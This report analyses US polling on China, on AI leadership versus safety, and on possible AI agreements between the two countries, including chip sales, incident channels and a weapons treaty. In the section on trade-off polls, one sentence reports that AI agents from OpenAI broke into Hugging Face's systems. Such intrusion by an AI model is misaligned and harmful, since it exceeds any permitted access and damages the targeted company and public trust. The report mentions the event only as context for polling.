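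The decline has not been steady. The Reagan Foundation (2025) recorded a rise from 48% to 60% between 2024 and 2025, before the sharp drop of 2026. Over the same year, the foundation also found less support for sending weapons to Ukraine (down 12 points), for defending a NATO ally by force (down 8) and for American engagement in the world generally (down 7). The war with Iran may have made Americans warier of any new conflict.

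In the November survey, 70% called defending Taiwan against Chinese aggression important, but many people have no firm view about fighting for Taiwan. When YouGov let people answer that they didn't know enough about the topic, 54% did so, 30% said the United States should help protect Taiwan with military force, and 16% said it should not.

### What connects these answers

In most of these results, Americans favor talks and trade that lower their own costs or dangers, and they oppose transfers that could strengthen China's military. Answers to the Council's 2025 question about goals for the relationship support this reading. The goals adults most often called "very important" were avoiding a military conflict (62%) and keeping the American lead in technology (58%). Reaching a trade agreement was very important to 46%.

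Americans are more willing to share medical research with China than AI research. In a pair of YouGov questions that differed only in the kind of research, 10% of adult citizens said American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, and 53% said they should not. For medical research, 39% said they should and 31% said they should not. Medical research could lead to treatments that help Americans, while AI research has obvious military uses.

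But several results don't fit. The hardest to explain is that 56% of Americans see China's economic power as the greater threat to the United States and only 29% its military power, yet most don't want to cut ordinary trade, which strengthens China's economy. Lower prices may matter more to them than the economic threat. AI may also be a special case in which security matters more than economics. In the American Compass survey, every generation was more concerned about Chinese AI progress in hacking and surveillance than in manufacturing, and in the Reagan Foundation's November poll 76% were concerned about China's military use of AI.

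Chinese investment also doesn't fit the simple pattern. A Chinese factory in Ohio would create American jobs and do little for China's military, but 59% of American Compass's respondents would prevent Chinese companies from investing in the United States. The wording probably contributed, since the argument against investment included the claim that Chinese companies would "ruin American companies, just like they did in China". Still, the result suggests that people also object to Chinese control and unfair competition. In the Reagan Institute's summer survey, 80% were concerned about Chinese purchases of American land and 75% about China's military expansion.

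Americans sometimes choose confrontation over calm. In the summer survey, 59% wanted the United States to press China publicly to release political prisoners, such as the newspaper publisher Jimmy Lai, even if this raised tensions. Such pressure could increase danger without any material benefit to Americans. However, respondents risk little by supporting it in a survey, and in 2025 only 38% told the Council that promoting human rights and democracy in China was a very important goal.

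Americans tend to accept dealings with China when they see a benefit at home, and to resist giving it technology, property or influence that it could use against them. This is an interpretation of separate polls, and many respondents may not hold their views strongly. Only 42% of Americans follow news about relations with China even somewhat closely, according to Montanaro.

### Which AI agreements would fit

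If this reading is right, Americans would probably support a channel for reporting AI incidents, because it could reduce the risk of a war or an accident and gives China no chips or computer code. They would probably support the two presidents' understanding that humans must take part in major military actions involving AI for the same reasons.

Public support is less certain for sharing methods for testing advanced models, which Bessent has also proposed. The 53% who oppose sharing AI research might oppose this too if they see it as the same thing, but people who see it as a safety measure might judge it more like medical research. YouGov asked about exchanges between companies, not between governments, so its figures don't show which comparison people would make.

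Americans look least likely to support an agreement that trades chip access for safety commitments, because most of them want to keep that access from China. Among those who told American Compass they would ban some or all chip sales, the most popular argument was that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government. People who think so might welcome Chinese safety commitments and still oppose allowing chip sales in exchange.

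None of these polls asked about such a trade, though, and people sometimes accept in a bargain what they reject on its own. In March 2026, for example, 74% of Republicans wanted to raise tariffs on China, yet 70% of Republicans would lower them if China bought more American farm products. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of Republicans gave both answers.

The comparison with chips is imperfect. Lower tariffs save Americans money and soybean shipments are easy to count, but selling chips would not make groceries cheaper, and a promise about AI safety is much harder to check. A deal limited to older chips would start with more support than one that included the most advanced chips, because 42% of American Compass's respondents would already sell older chips or better ones, while 9% would sell the most advanced. If all of the 42% backed the deal, it would still need about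 one in seven of the people who now want a complete ban to reach a majority.

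## Leading China in AI against making AI safe

Most Americans want the United States to lead the world in AI, and most also want companies to develop it carefully, even if that takes longer. When pollsters make people choose between the two, far more of them usually choose caution. The gap tends to be smaller when the question names China as the rival, and one poll from September 2026 found no gap.

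American officials often describe leading in AI and making it safe as alternatives. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI czar David Sacks have all argued that regulation could make the country lose its technological lead over China. Opponents could make the same argument against any AI agreement with China that slows American companies, so it matters how many voters find it persuasive.

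### How much Americans want to lead

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

The research organization RAND asked 2,000 adults a similar question in the spring of 2025, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of these, 72% answered 6 or higher, including 37% who answered 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win.

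Most of the gap between Pew's headline figure of 43% and RAND's 72% comes from which answers each one counted. RAND's 72% includes everyone who answered one step or more above the midpoint. Only 44% gave a 9 or a 10, which is almost exactly Pew's share for "extremely" or "very" important. Pew could equally have reported that 77% of Americans consider AI leadership at least somewhat important. Words and numbers don't match up precisely, and the surveys were more than a year apart, so the close match may be partly luck.

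"Crucial" is also a strong label for a 6 out of 10, which is a lukewarm answer. The wording of the options can shift answers too. RAND defined a 10 as "critical to the national interest", and some people who would call AI leadership "very important" might hesitate to call it that.

Neither question presented leadership as a tradeoff. A respondent could give it a 10 and also give AI safety, lower prices and clean water a 10. Ratings like these can show that few Americans are indifferent to leading in AI, but not what people would give up for it.

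Question order may have raised Pew's figure a little. In Pew Research Center's (2026) published questionnaire, the leadership question comes right after one about whether China or the United States is more advanced in AI. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they already had China in mind when they rated the importance of leading.

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. The answers were nearly identical to those on American leadership, with 72% choosing 6 or higher and 38% choosing 10. People who said they were more familiar with AI applications tended to rate American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. But they were about as concerned as everyone else about a Chinese lead.

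RAND infers that worry about a Chinese lead comes from people's general view of the rivalry with China and has little to do with AI itself. That is plausible, but the same result could appear if familiarity with AI made some people more worried and others less. If RAND is right, the worry should ease as Americans' opinion of China improves, which RAND could test by repeating the survey.

### Who Americans think is ahead

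Few Americans think the United States is ahead of China in AI. In Pew's June survey, 12% said the United States was more advanced in developing AI, 36% said China was, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. The share who said China was ahead was 36% among both people who use AI chatbots and people who don't, but users were less often unsure and more often said the United States was ahead.

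Americans were already doubtful about their country's progress in AI in 2025, when Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which is concerned with American competitiveness in technology, polled adults. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 22% said the country was falling behind others in AI, 12% said it was moving ahead, 34% said it was keeping pace, and 32% were unsure.

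Only 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) contrasts this with the mid-1960s, when nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of Russia in space. Pew's 12% is the better comparison with the 1965 figure because both are judgments about the present rather than forecasts, and it makes the contrast even larger.

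At least a third of Americans think China already leads in AI, which complicates any question that warns of "losing the lead" to China. Some of them may want to catch up urgently, while others may feel that the United States has less to lose by being careful. Pollsters could find out which reaction is more common if they broke down answers to trade-off questions by which country respondents think is ahead.

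### Ratings of several goals

A September 2026 AP-NORC survey reveals a little about the public's priorities because it asked people to rate several goals. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most gave the same rating to growing the economy and limiting environmental harm. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer did so for competing with countries like China, the lowest share for any of these six goals (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

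In a national Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China in AI, compared with just under half in AP-NORC's poll. The Quinnipiac figure comes from Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The difference is probably mostly due to which answers each figure counts. Quinnipiac's 91% for the importance of setting guardrails on AI includes 17% who called them only "somewhat important". If its China figure also includes such answers, it is comparable to Pew's 77%, not to AP-NORC's figure.

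Safety ranked above competition in both surveys. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports the same order in a March 2026 poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign. The campaign represents musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens, so it had an interest in that result.

Many Americans consider both AI safety and competing with other countries important. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety should come before staying ahead in innovation and 69% considered competing with China important, so at least 50% of adults must have given both answers (81 + 69 − 100). In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% said both.

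The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls were taken at a time of unusual alarm about AI. In July, a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. These events may have raised the safety figures, but probably not by much. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the break-in. Gallup's 80% figure is from the year before these events.

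### Polls that make people choose

The AI Policy Institute asked early versions of the trade-off question in June 2024, according to TIME. It asked 1,040 people to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach. But the institute, which advocates caution, described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so someone worried mainly about China could easily have chosen it too.

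A second question in the same poll named China. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The drop in support for the safety option from 75% to 50% may not be due to naming China, because the option also changed, from controlling certain releases to stopping powerful AI everywhere. Neither safety option involved the United States falling behind.

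Later pollsters, including Gallup in 2025, have used simpler pairs of options. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* surveyed 1,001 registered voters, about three-quarters of whom spoke to an interviewer by phone. In June 2026, the communications firm Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 registered voters which of two statements came closer to their view, "even if neither is exactly right". In mid-September, the online survey *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters whether they prioritized safety or innovation.

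| Poll | Reason offered for speed | Safety or caution | Speed or innovation | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, 2025 | none | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | staying ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | – |
| Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | leading the world and securing AI's benefits | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | none | 76% | 12% | 11% |

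No more than a quarter of respondents in any of these polls chose speed. Support was highest when the question gave a reason for developing AI quickly. Gallup's speed option mentioned weaker rules but no benefit, so its 9% is probably close to the lowest support that fast development can get. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, so a person who worries about stolen passwords but not about dangerous AI would have chosen the same answer as someone who fears both.

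The word "careful" helps the safety side, since few people would call themselves careless and a voter can favor care without wanting any particular law. However, polls with less flattering wording also show support for safeguards. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, most voters said that protecting the public interest should take priority over promoting innovation, and 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

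None of the four polls in the table presented falling behind China as a consequence of caution, so respondents could assume that the United States would be careful and stay ahead. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that could let China take the lead, and a majority still preferred the rules, as Swartz reports. In March 2025, the firm had described the downside as American companies becoming less competitive globally, and a majority of its 2,299 respondents preferred stricter rules then too. Most respondents to the 2025 survey also supported keeping America's lead in AI and slowing China's progress.

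In a September 2026 poll by Harvard's Center for American Political Studies and the Harris polling firms, two-thirds of voters gave safe use of AI priority over competition with China (Stagwell, *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll*, 2026).

The exception is a poll by the news organization Politico, also from September 2026, in which 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). If half of all respondents rejected the slowdown, at least 13% of all respondents rejected it despite seeing a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

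Politico's result seems to conflict with Change Research's, since both pollsters mentioned falling behind. The difference may come from what each offered voters in return. Change Research offered stricter rules, which people can believe won't slow American companies much in practice. Politico asked about slowing down itself, so its respondents had less reason to believe that.

When a Quinnipiac poll asked what American AI companies should do, without mentioning other countries, 77% favored slowing or stopping. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% said companies should slow down and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Only 14% wanted to continue at the current pace and 5% to speed up, the Egyptian news site El Balad reports. Opinion was divided when slowing down could mean falling behind.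 The samples and answer options also differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to foreign competition, but competition probably explains a good part of it.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The most systematic test of wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's eight questions on federal oversight in June 2026. Five were forced choices, and three asked whether respondents supported or opposed a single proposal.

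| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | Against | 
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch approach | 68% | 20% |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% |
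| Formal review before release | Oppose | 65% | 19% |
| National-security testing by the federal government | Oppose | 59% | 23% |

A majority supported oversight every time, and even the weakest result, on national-security testing, was better than 5 to 2. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and most of that variation seems to come from what the institute proposed and what it offered instead. The institute attributes the range to framing, which is only partly right because the questions also covered different policies. The two questions on formal review come closest to isolating the effect of format. Formal review got 68% as a forced choice and 65% as a single proposal, a gap within the survey's margin of error. On average, forced choices drew only about 3 points more support for oversight than single proposals did.

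In another set of questions, the institute asked about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Support depended on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

This helps explain why other polls on halting AI differ so much. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an organization that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of adults in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. Quinnipiac found 30% in favor of stopping, but its respondents could also choose to slow AI down. Many people who support a pause when asked only about that would probably accept something milder.

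Stating a purpose also raises support. When AP-NORC asked only about the pace of AI development, 64% said it was too fast, 27% said it was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. In Quinnipiac's poll, which described slowing and stopping as ways to allow time for evaluating safety, 77% supported one or the other. Some people who are content with the pace may still accept a delay for that reason.

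The institute's eight questions cover many objections to regulation but, as the institute describes them, none presented falling behind China as the alternative, though American officials raise that objection most often. The results are good evidence that support for oversight doesn't depend on a single wording, but little evidence of how many people would still support it if they thought it meant falling behind China.

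### A before-and-after test of the China argument

In 2024, America's New Majority Project tested that objection by asking voters about the pace of AI development before and after raising the possibility that China could take the lead.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit AI development | 66% | 50% | −16 |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% | +14 |
| Neither answer | 15% | 17% | +2 |

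The China argument cut voters' preference for limits over speed from 47 points to 17. Assuming hardly anyone moved the other way, about a quarter of the people who had wanted limits dropped that answer. That is a large effect for one argument in one survey, but still only a third of voters chose speed.

Because the same people answered both times, differences between samples can't explain the change. But hearing about the danger of a Chinese lead and then being asked the same question again may have suggested to some respondents that the pollster expected a different answer, which would exaggerate the effect. Others may have repeated their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which would hide some of it. A pollster could avoid both problems by asking everyone only once, after mentioning China to a randomly chosen half of the sample.

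The survey also measured the argument's effect within minutes of presenting it. In a real debate, voters would hear the argument many times, which could strengthen its effect, but they would also hear replies. An opponent might say that an AI system that escapes human control is dangerous whichever country built it. Support for limits might then recover some of the 16 points.

The project's own position makes the result more informative. It warns that limits on American AI could let China take the lead, and it advises readers that the Chinese threat can weaken support for restrictions. It therefore had good reason to test a strong version of the argument, yet it acknowledges that supporters of rapid development remained a minority.

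The answers to another question in the survey suggest why. In that question, 43% of voters said that the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home, while 33% wanted fast development after hearing the argument. At least one voter in ten therefore agreed that a Chinese lead was the greater danger but did not want America to speed up.

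Some of them may think that careful development will produce better AI in the end. Others may prefer to slow China down, for example by refusing to sell it advanced chips, which most of American Compass's respondents favored. A politician who wants to turn fear of China into support for deregulation has to persuade people that neither approach would be enough.

### How far the China argument goes

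The other polls allow two rough checks on the size of the effect. In September 2026, 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of innovation, while about 67% in the Harvard and Harris poll put it ahead of competition with China, about 14 points fewer. In the four simpler forced choices, 9% and 12% of respondents chose speed when the question gave no reason for it, and about 20% and 25% chose it when the reason was national leadership or staying ahead of countries like China.

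Both comparisons suggest that the argument is worth between 10 and 15 points, close to what America's New Majority Project measured. But they are weaker evidence than they seem because each compares different surveys. For example, Quinnipiac sampled all adults, while Harvard and Harris sampled voters, who are older on average. Older Americans care more about leading in AI, so voters would probably favor competition more even if the questions were worded identically.

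An effect of that size can't produce a majority for unrestricted development, because so few people support it to begin with. It would also do little to help opponents of particular safety rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. As a rough guide, if a reminder about China moved 16 points from support to opposition, 70% would still support the standards and 25% would oppose them.

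The argument is more likely to succeed against a slowdown by the United States alone. Politico's respondents were divided closely enough that a modest shift could create a majority on either side. They were weighing the disadvantage of slowing down while a competitor continues. An agreement that made China slow down too would reduce that disadvantage if Beijing complied.

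## Support for AI agreements with China

Few pollsters have asked Americans about an AI agreement with China, and none seems to have described one that would slow development in both countries. Large majorities usually support milder forms of cooperation, but most of the questions mention a danger that cooperation would reduce and leave out its drawbacks. When Fox News asked voters to choose between cooperating and acting independently, they split almost evenly.

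### The polls

Only two of the surveys in the table name China. One is a September 2026 survey of registered voters commissioned by NTI and ReThink Media, and the other is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which surveyed Republican voters in May 2026. Balara reports that Fox News asked voters about coordinating with other countries. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has asked twice about an international weapons treaty, most recently in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

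| Poll | Respondents | Question, in short | Kind of agreement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTI, September 2026 | Registered voters | Does working with China on nuclear, AI and bioterrorism threats serve US security? | Any cooperation | 79% yes |
| NTI, September 2026 | Registered voters | Manage AI risks responsibly and work with China, or advance AI as fast as possible? | Any cooperation | 85% for working with China |
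| NTI, September 2026 | Registered voters | Should the US and China have shared safety rules on making and modifying pathogens? | Shared safety rules | 82% support |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | Republican voters | Should Trump negotiate an agreement that makes China accept American AI rules? | Shared rules on American terms | 77% support, 9% oppose |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Registered voters | Coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, or act independently? | Any coordination (no mention of China) | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently |
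| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | Adults | Should the US work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it? | International treaty | 74% favor |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2024 | Registered voters | Should the US work for a treaty banning such weapons? | International treaty | 81% favor |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2024 | Registered voters | Should the US work for an international agency to regulate large AI projects? | International regulator | Voters in favor |

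The last four rows aren't specifically about an agreement with Beijing. An international treaty would presumably be open to China, but respondents may have been thinking of American allies, the United Nations or nobody in particular.

### The September 2026 poll

YouGov interviewed 1,000 voters for NTI on 10–14 September, shortly before Xi's state visit. Yu (余) paraphrases the questions in Chinese, and NTI's English summary gives the substance of two.

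The 79% who said that cooperation serves national security were asked about three dangers at once, which NTI lists as "nuclear risks, AI development, and bioterrorism". Someone who wants nuclear arms control with China and has never thought about AI could easily have said yes. According to the headline of Yu's article, though, eight in ten Americans favor cooperation with China on AI safety.

The nuclear part might have produced a result like this by itself. In the same poll, 83% supported engaging with China to prevent a nuclear arms race. In a January YouGov poll for the same two sponsors, 91% of voters wanted a new nuclear agreement with Russia, either to maintain current limits (34%) or to reduce both arsenals further (57%). More Americans call Russia an enemy than China, so voters evidently don't need to like a country to want a deal with it about a danger they fear. They may feel the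 same about AI, but AI is newer and brings commercial benefits. YouGov could find out by asking a third of the sample about each danger separately.

The 79% figure also does not measure support for a policy, because someone can believe that cooperation would serve American security and still doubt that Beijing would offer it on acceptable terms.

The 85% comes from a forced choice. One option was to manage AI risks responsibly and work with China to reduce them, and the other was to prioritize advancing AI as fast as possible. Neither option fit voters who want strict safety rules at home but no dealings with Beijing, and most of them probably chose the one that included safety. Yu also describes the choice more briefly as working with China to reduce AI risks or winning the AI race as soon as possible. If YouGov's wording was closer to that, the result would be more impressive, because winning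 is a more attractive goal than speed.

Other polls suggest that most of the option's support came from its caution. Gallup and the *Trump and AI* survey offered speed without giving a reason for it, and 9% and 12% chose it. Neither poll included cooperation with China in the cautious option. In NTI's poll no more than 15% can have chosen speed, so adding cooperation with China to the cautious option seems to have driven away very few people. This supports NTI's result, since voters who strongly objected to dealing with Beijing could have chosen speed instead. But it doesn't show that cooperation attracted anyone, because caution alone would have won by about as much.

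The question on pathogens, which 82% answered favorably, is the most specific of the three. It covers a single policy and specifies China, the danger and the kind of agreement. The rules would apply to new technologies for making and modifying pathogens. These include AI, but such an agreement could consist mostly of rules for laboratories. Yu's account mentions no drawbacks, such as inspections of American laboratories or slower drug research, and few people would object to making a man-made epidemic less likely if doing so had no drawbacks.

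In a fourth question, 34% said the United States should regard China as an adversary in AI development. The word in Yu's article, 對手, can also mean "rival" or "opponent", and an American voter might accept one of these labels but reject another. If YouGov put both questions to the whole sample, at least 19% of voters (85 + 34 − 100) chose this label and also wanted cooperation, which is more than half of those who chose it.

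YouGov also found that 81% of voters worried that AI could cause a nuclear or biological disaster. If that question came before the ones on cooperation, respondents would have had such a disaster in mind when they judged a way of preventing one.

As NTI and Yu describe them, none of these questions mentions a limit on American AI development, a concession to China or a way to check whether China complies. NTI would probably reply that it asked about the choice Washington is debating. Yu writes that the fear of losing the lead to China is still the mainstream view among American politicians and in the industry, and a question that asks people to choose between cooperation and speed is a direct test of that view. NTI could add that support stayed between 79% and 85% across questions that differed in subject and format, and that voters can't judge the terms of a treaty nobody has drafted.

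The reply is reasonable, but similar results across the questions would be stronger evidence if one of them had included a drawback, because omitting drawbacks could raise support on all of them. If the poll measures only support for an agreement in principle, it is a reason to hold talks, which the two governments have since begun, but it gives little indication of what American negotiators could sign.

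### Coordinating or acting independently

On 15–18 May 2026, just after the Beijing summit, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Of these voters, 51% chose coordination and 49% chose acting independently. Balara reports that 80% in the same poll said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

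At least 29% of voters (80 + 49 − 100) must therefore have wanted both regulation that puts the public first and independent action by the United States. None of the answers in NTI's forced choice suited these voters. If most of them would have chosen NTI's cautious option, perhaps a third of the 85% would prefer safety without cooperation.

That estimate is rough, and the Fox News question also has problems. "Act independently" is an appealing phrase, while "coordinate" may suggest letting foreigners influence American law. The question doesn't mention any danger that a country can't handle alone. A voter could want Congress to write AI laws without foreign advice and still want an agreement with China to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. The question also doesn't name China, so some of the 51% may have been thinking of coordination with Britain or Japan.

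Support for a safety agreement with China is probably higher than Fox News found and lower than NTI found. A question that described a danger both countries face and also offered the option to "make our own rules and keep out of agreements with China" would give a more accurate figure, probably between 51% and 85%.

People who want cooperation may also want to keep competing. Two days after the NTI interviews ended, YouGov began a survey for CBS News in which most adults said the United States must develop AI faster than China. If voters and adults in general think alike on this, at least a third of the public wants both to outpace China and to work with it on AI's risks. These people would more easily accept an agreement that limits what terrorists can do with AI than one that limits how fast American companies can improve it.

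### An agreement on American terms

Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation on 8–10 May, just before Trump left for Beijing. The margin of error was 4 points. The question described a face-to-face negotiation in which Trump could "force" the Chinese "to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". The rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, ensure that AI never controls nuclear weapons, and let America, not China, set the global standard. Of the respondents, 47% strongly supported negotiating this kind of agreement, 30% somewhat supported it, 9% opposed it and 14% were not sure.

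The survey question describes a deal that would appeal strongly to Republican voters, because Trump negotiates it and China makes all the concessions. Respondents had also just answered questions about terrorists exploiting AI and about Trump's call for safeguards. A real agreement would almost certainly commit both countries, and Beijing would want something in return.

The organization's press release left most of this out. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* reports 77% support for Trump "directly negotiating a set of rules on AI with China". A reader would take that to mean that both sides would make concessions.

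It is unclear how much the word "force" contributed to support. Third Way, a center-left think tank that has polled voters on China, finds that they want the United States to prevail on its core interests and to get concrete benefits from the relationship, such as jobs and fair competition. This suggests that the one-sided terms helped. But about three-quarters of Republicans also backed cooperation in NTI's poll, which apparently included nothing about forcing China to do anything. Neither poll described any drawbacks, so the similar results may only mean that most Republicans will accept an AI deal with China when no drawback is mentioned.

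Trump's name may also have affected support. In the same survey, 77% supported a plan he was considering for the government to test advanced AI systems before release, the same share as supported negotiating with China. A cleaner test would ask half the sample the original question and the other half about "rules that both countries would have to follow". Any drop in support would show how many Republicans wanted an agreement only on American terms.

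### Support after hearing both sides

The Program for Public Consultation, by contrast, has respondents consider objections before they answer. According to the program's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, respondents read a short briefing, judge arguments for and against a proposal, and then recommend what their elected officials should do. Experts from each side of the debate check that the material is accurate and includes the strongest arguments.

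The 2025 survey polled 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August. One proposal was for the United States to work toward a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can use AI to fire on targets without human control, and an international agency to enforce the ban. The American government opposed such a ban and was developing these weapons.

Between 60% and 64% of respondents found each argument against the treaty convincing, including the warning that the United States and its allies would restrict themselves while enemies who chose to use such weapons could gain the upper hand. More respondents, between 74% and 81%, were convinced by the arguments in favor, including that the risk of the weapons getting out of control is too high. In the end, 74% favored the treaty.

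If at least 60% of adults found the argument about enemies convincing and 74% favored the treaty, at least 34% did both. They accepted that an enemy might gain an advantage but still thought the treaty was worth it. This is the table's strongest evidence that support for an AI agreement can survive the main objection to it.

The 74% may still include some reluctant supporters. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire for the survey, shows such support for a domestic proposal to have the government test AI programs used for decisions such as loans and hiring. Respondents rated the proposal's acceptability from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", and then said whether they favored or opposed it. 79% favored the tests, but only 70% had rated them above 5, so at least 9% of adults favored a proposal they considered tolerable at best.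 If the treaty had similar supporters, some of them might change sides once an opposing campaign began.

The result also can't be applied directly to China. The argument mentioned "enemies", and some respondents may have been thinking of Russia, Iran or a terrorist group. The treaty came with an enforcement agency, which partly addresses the fear of cheating, while the agreements that Washington and Beijing have discussed do not include one. Banning a weapon requires little sacrifice from ordinary Americans. A limit on the AI models that companies sell could deprive them of better products or higher investment returns, and respondents might weigh an argument about enemies differently if they expected to make that sacrifice themselves.

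### The decline since 2024

In the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covered 3,610 registered voters, 81% favored the weapons treaty. Support was 7 points lower in the later survey. That drop is about twice the margin of error for the difference between the two surveys, but the later survey covered all adults, not just registered voters.

Other questions from the two surveys suggest that the change of sample doesn't fully explain the drop in support. If adults who aren't registered to vote were less willing to support AI rules in general, support should have fallen by a similar amount on every proposal.

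| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test decision-making AI before use | 81% | 79% | −2 |
| Audit AI programs already in use | 77% | 78% | +1 |
| Make companies disclose training data to the government | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| Ban deepfakes in political advertising | 84% | 80% | −4 |
| Require labels on public deepfakes | 83% | 80% | −3 |
| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | −7 |

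The treaty lost more support than any domestic proposal. The argument about enemies can explain the loss only if it was new in 2025 or had become more persuasive. Arguments against regulation in general did become more persuasive. The share of people convinced that the government should step in only when there is clear evidence of a problem rose from 51% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. Yet support for testing AI before use, which this argument opposed, hardly changed. The treaty's larger loss must therefore have had something to do with weapons or treaties. Americans had by then seen years of drone warfare in Ukraine, and some may have concluded that the United States needs such weapons, though the survey didn't ask about this.

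The 2024 survey also found that voters favored an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects. Of the proposals in the polls, this one comes closest to an agreement that could limit the development of powerful AI. A briefing first told respondents that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, while others think these concerns are exaggerated. The survey is from February 2024, well before the two governments began their AI dialogue.

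### An experiment from 2018

Concern about an AI race with China predates ChatGPT. In June 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had YouGov run an experiment on 2,000 American adults, which they published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They randomly assigned some respondents to read one of three short articles about an AI arms race between the United States and China: a case for the United States staying ahead, a warning that a race could lead to a catastrophic war, or an appeal to the common interests of humanity. A control group read no article.

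All respondents then judged two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. Many agreed with both, although Zhang and Dafoe had expected people to see the statements as conflicting. The researchers concluded that anyone warning the public about an arms race would need to explain the trade-offs between the two policies.

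The 2026 polls mostly repeat this pattern, with majorities favoring both staying ahead and cooperating. Pollsters could learn more from a conjoint experiment, in which respondents see pairs of imaginary agreements with randomly chosen terms and pick the one they prefer from each pair. One agreement might require inspections of data centers and delay new American models by six months, while another has no inspections and no delay. Because the terms vary independently, researchers can measure how inspections, a delay or chip sales to China each change how often people choose an agreement, averaged over all the other terms. They could then see how many supporters each concession would lose and whether inspections could win them back.

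### Which agreements have the most support

The ranking below shows how well polling supports each agreement with China, based on the size of the majority and how closely the poll question matches the agreement. None of the polls above had a separate question about agreements marked "never."

| Rank | Agreement with China | Closest evidence | Have pollsters asked about it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
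| 1 | Shared rules against engineered pathogens | 82% support | Yes, but without costs |
| 2 | General cooperation on AI risk | 79% and 85% for cooperation, but 51% for coordinating with other countries | Yes, but without terms |
| 3 | Enforced ban on lethal autonomous weapons | 74% support after hearing both sides | Only as an international treaty |
| 4 | Agency to regulate large AI projects | Voters in favor in 2024 | Only as an international agency |
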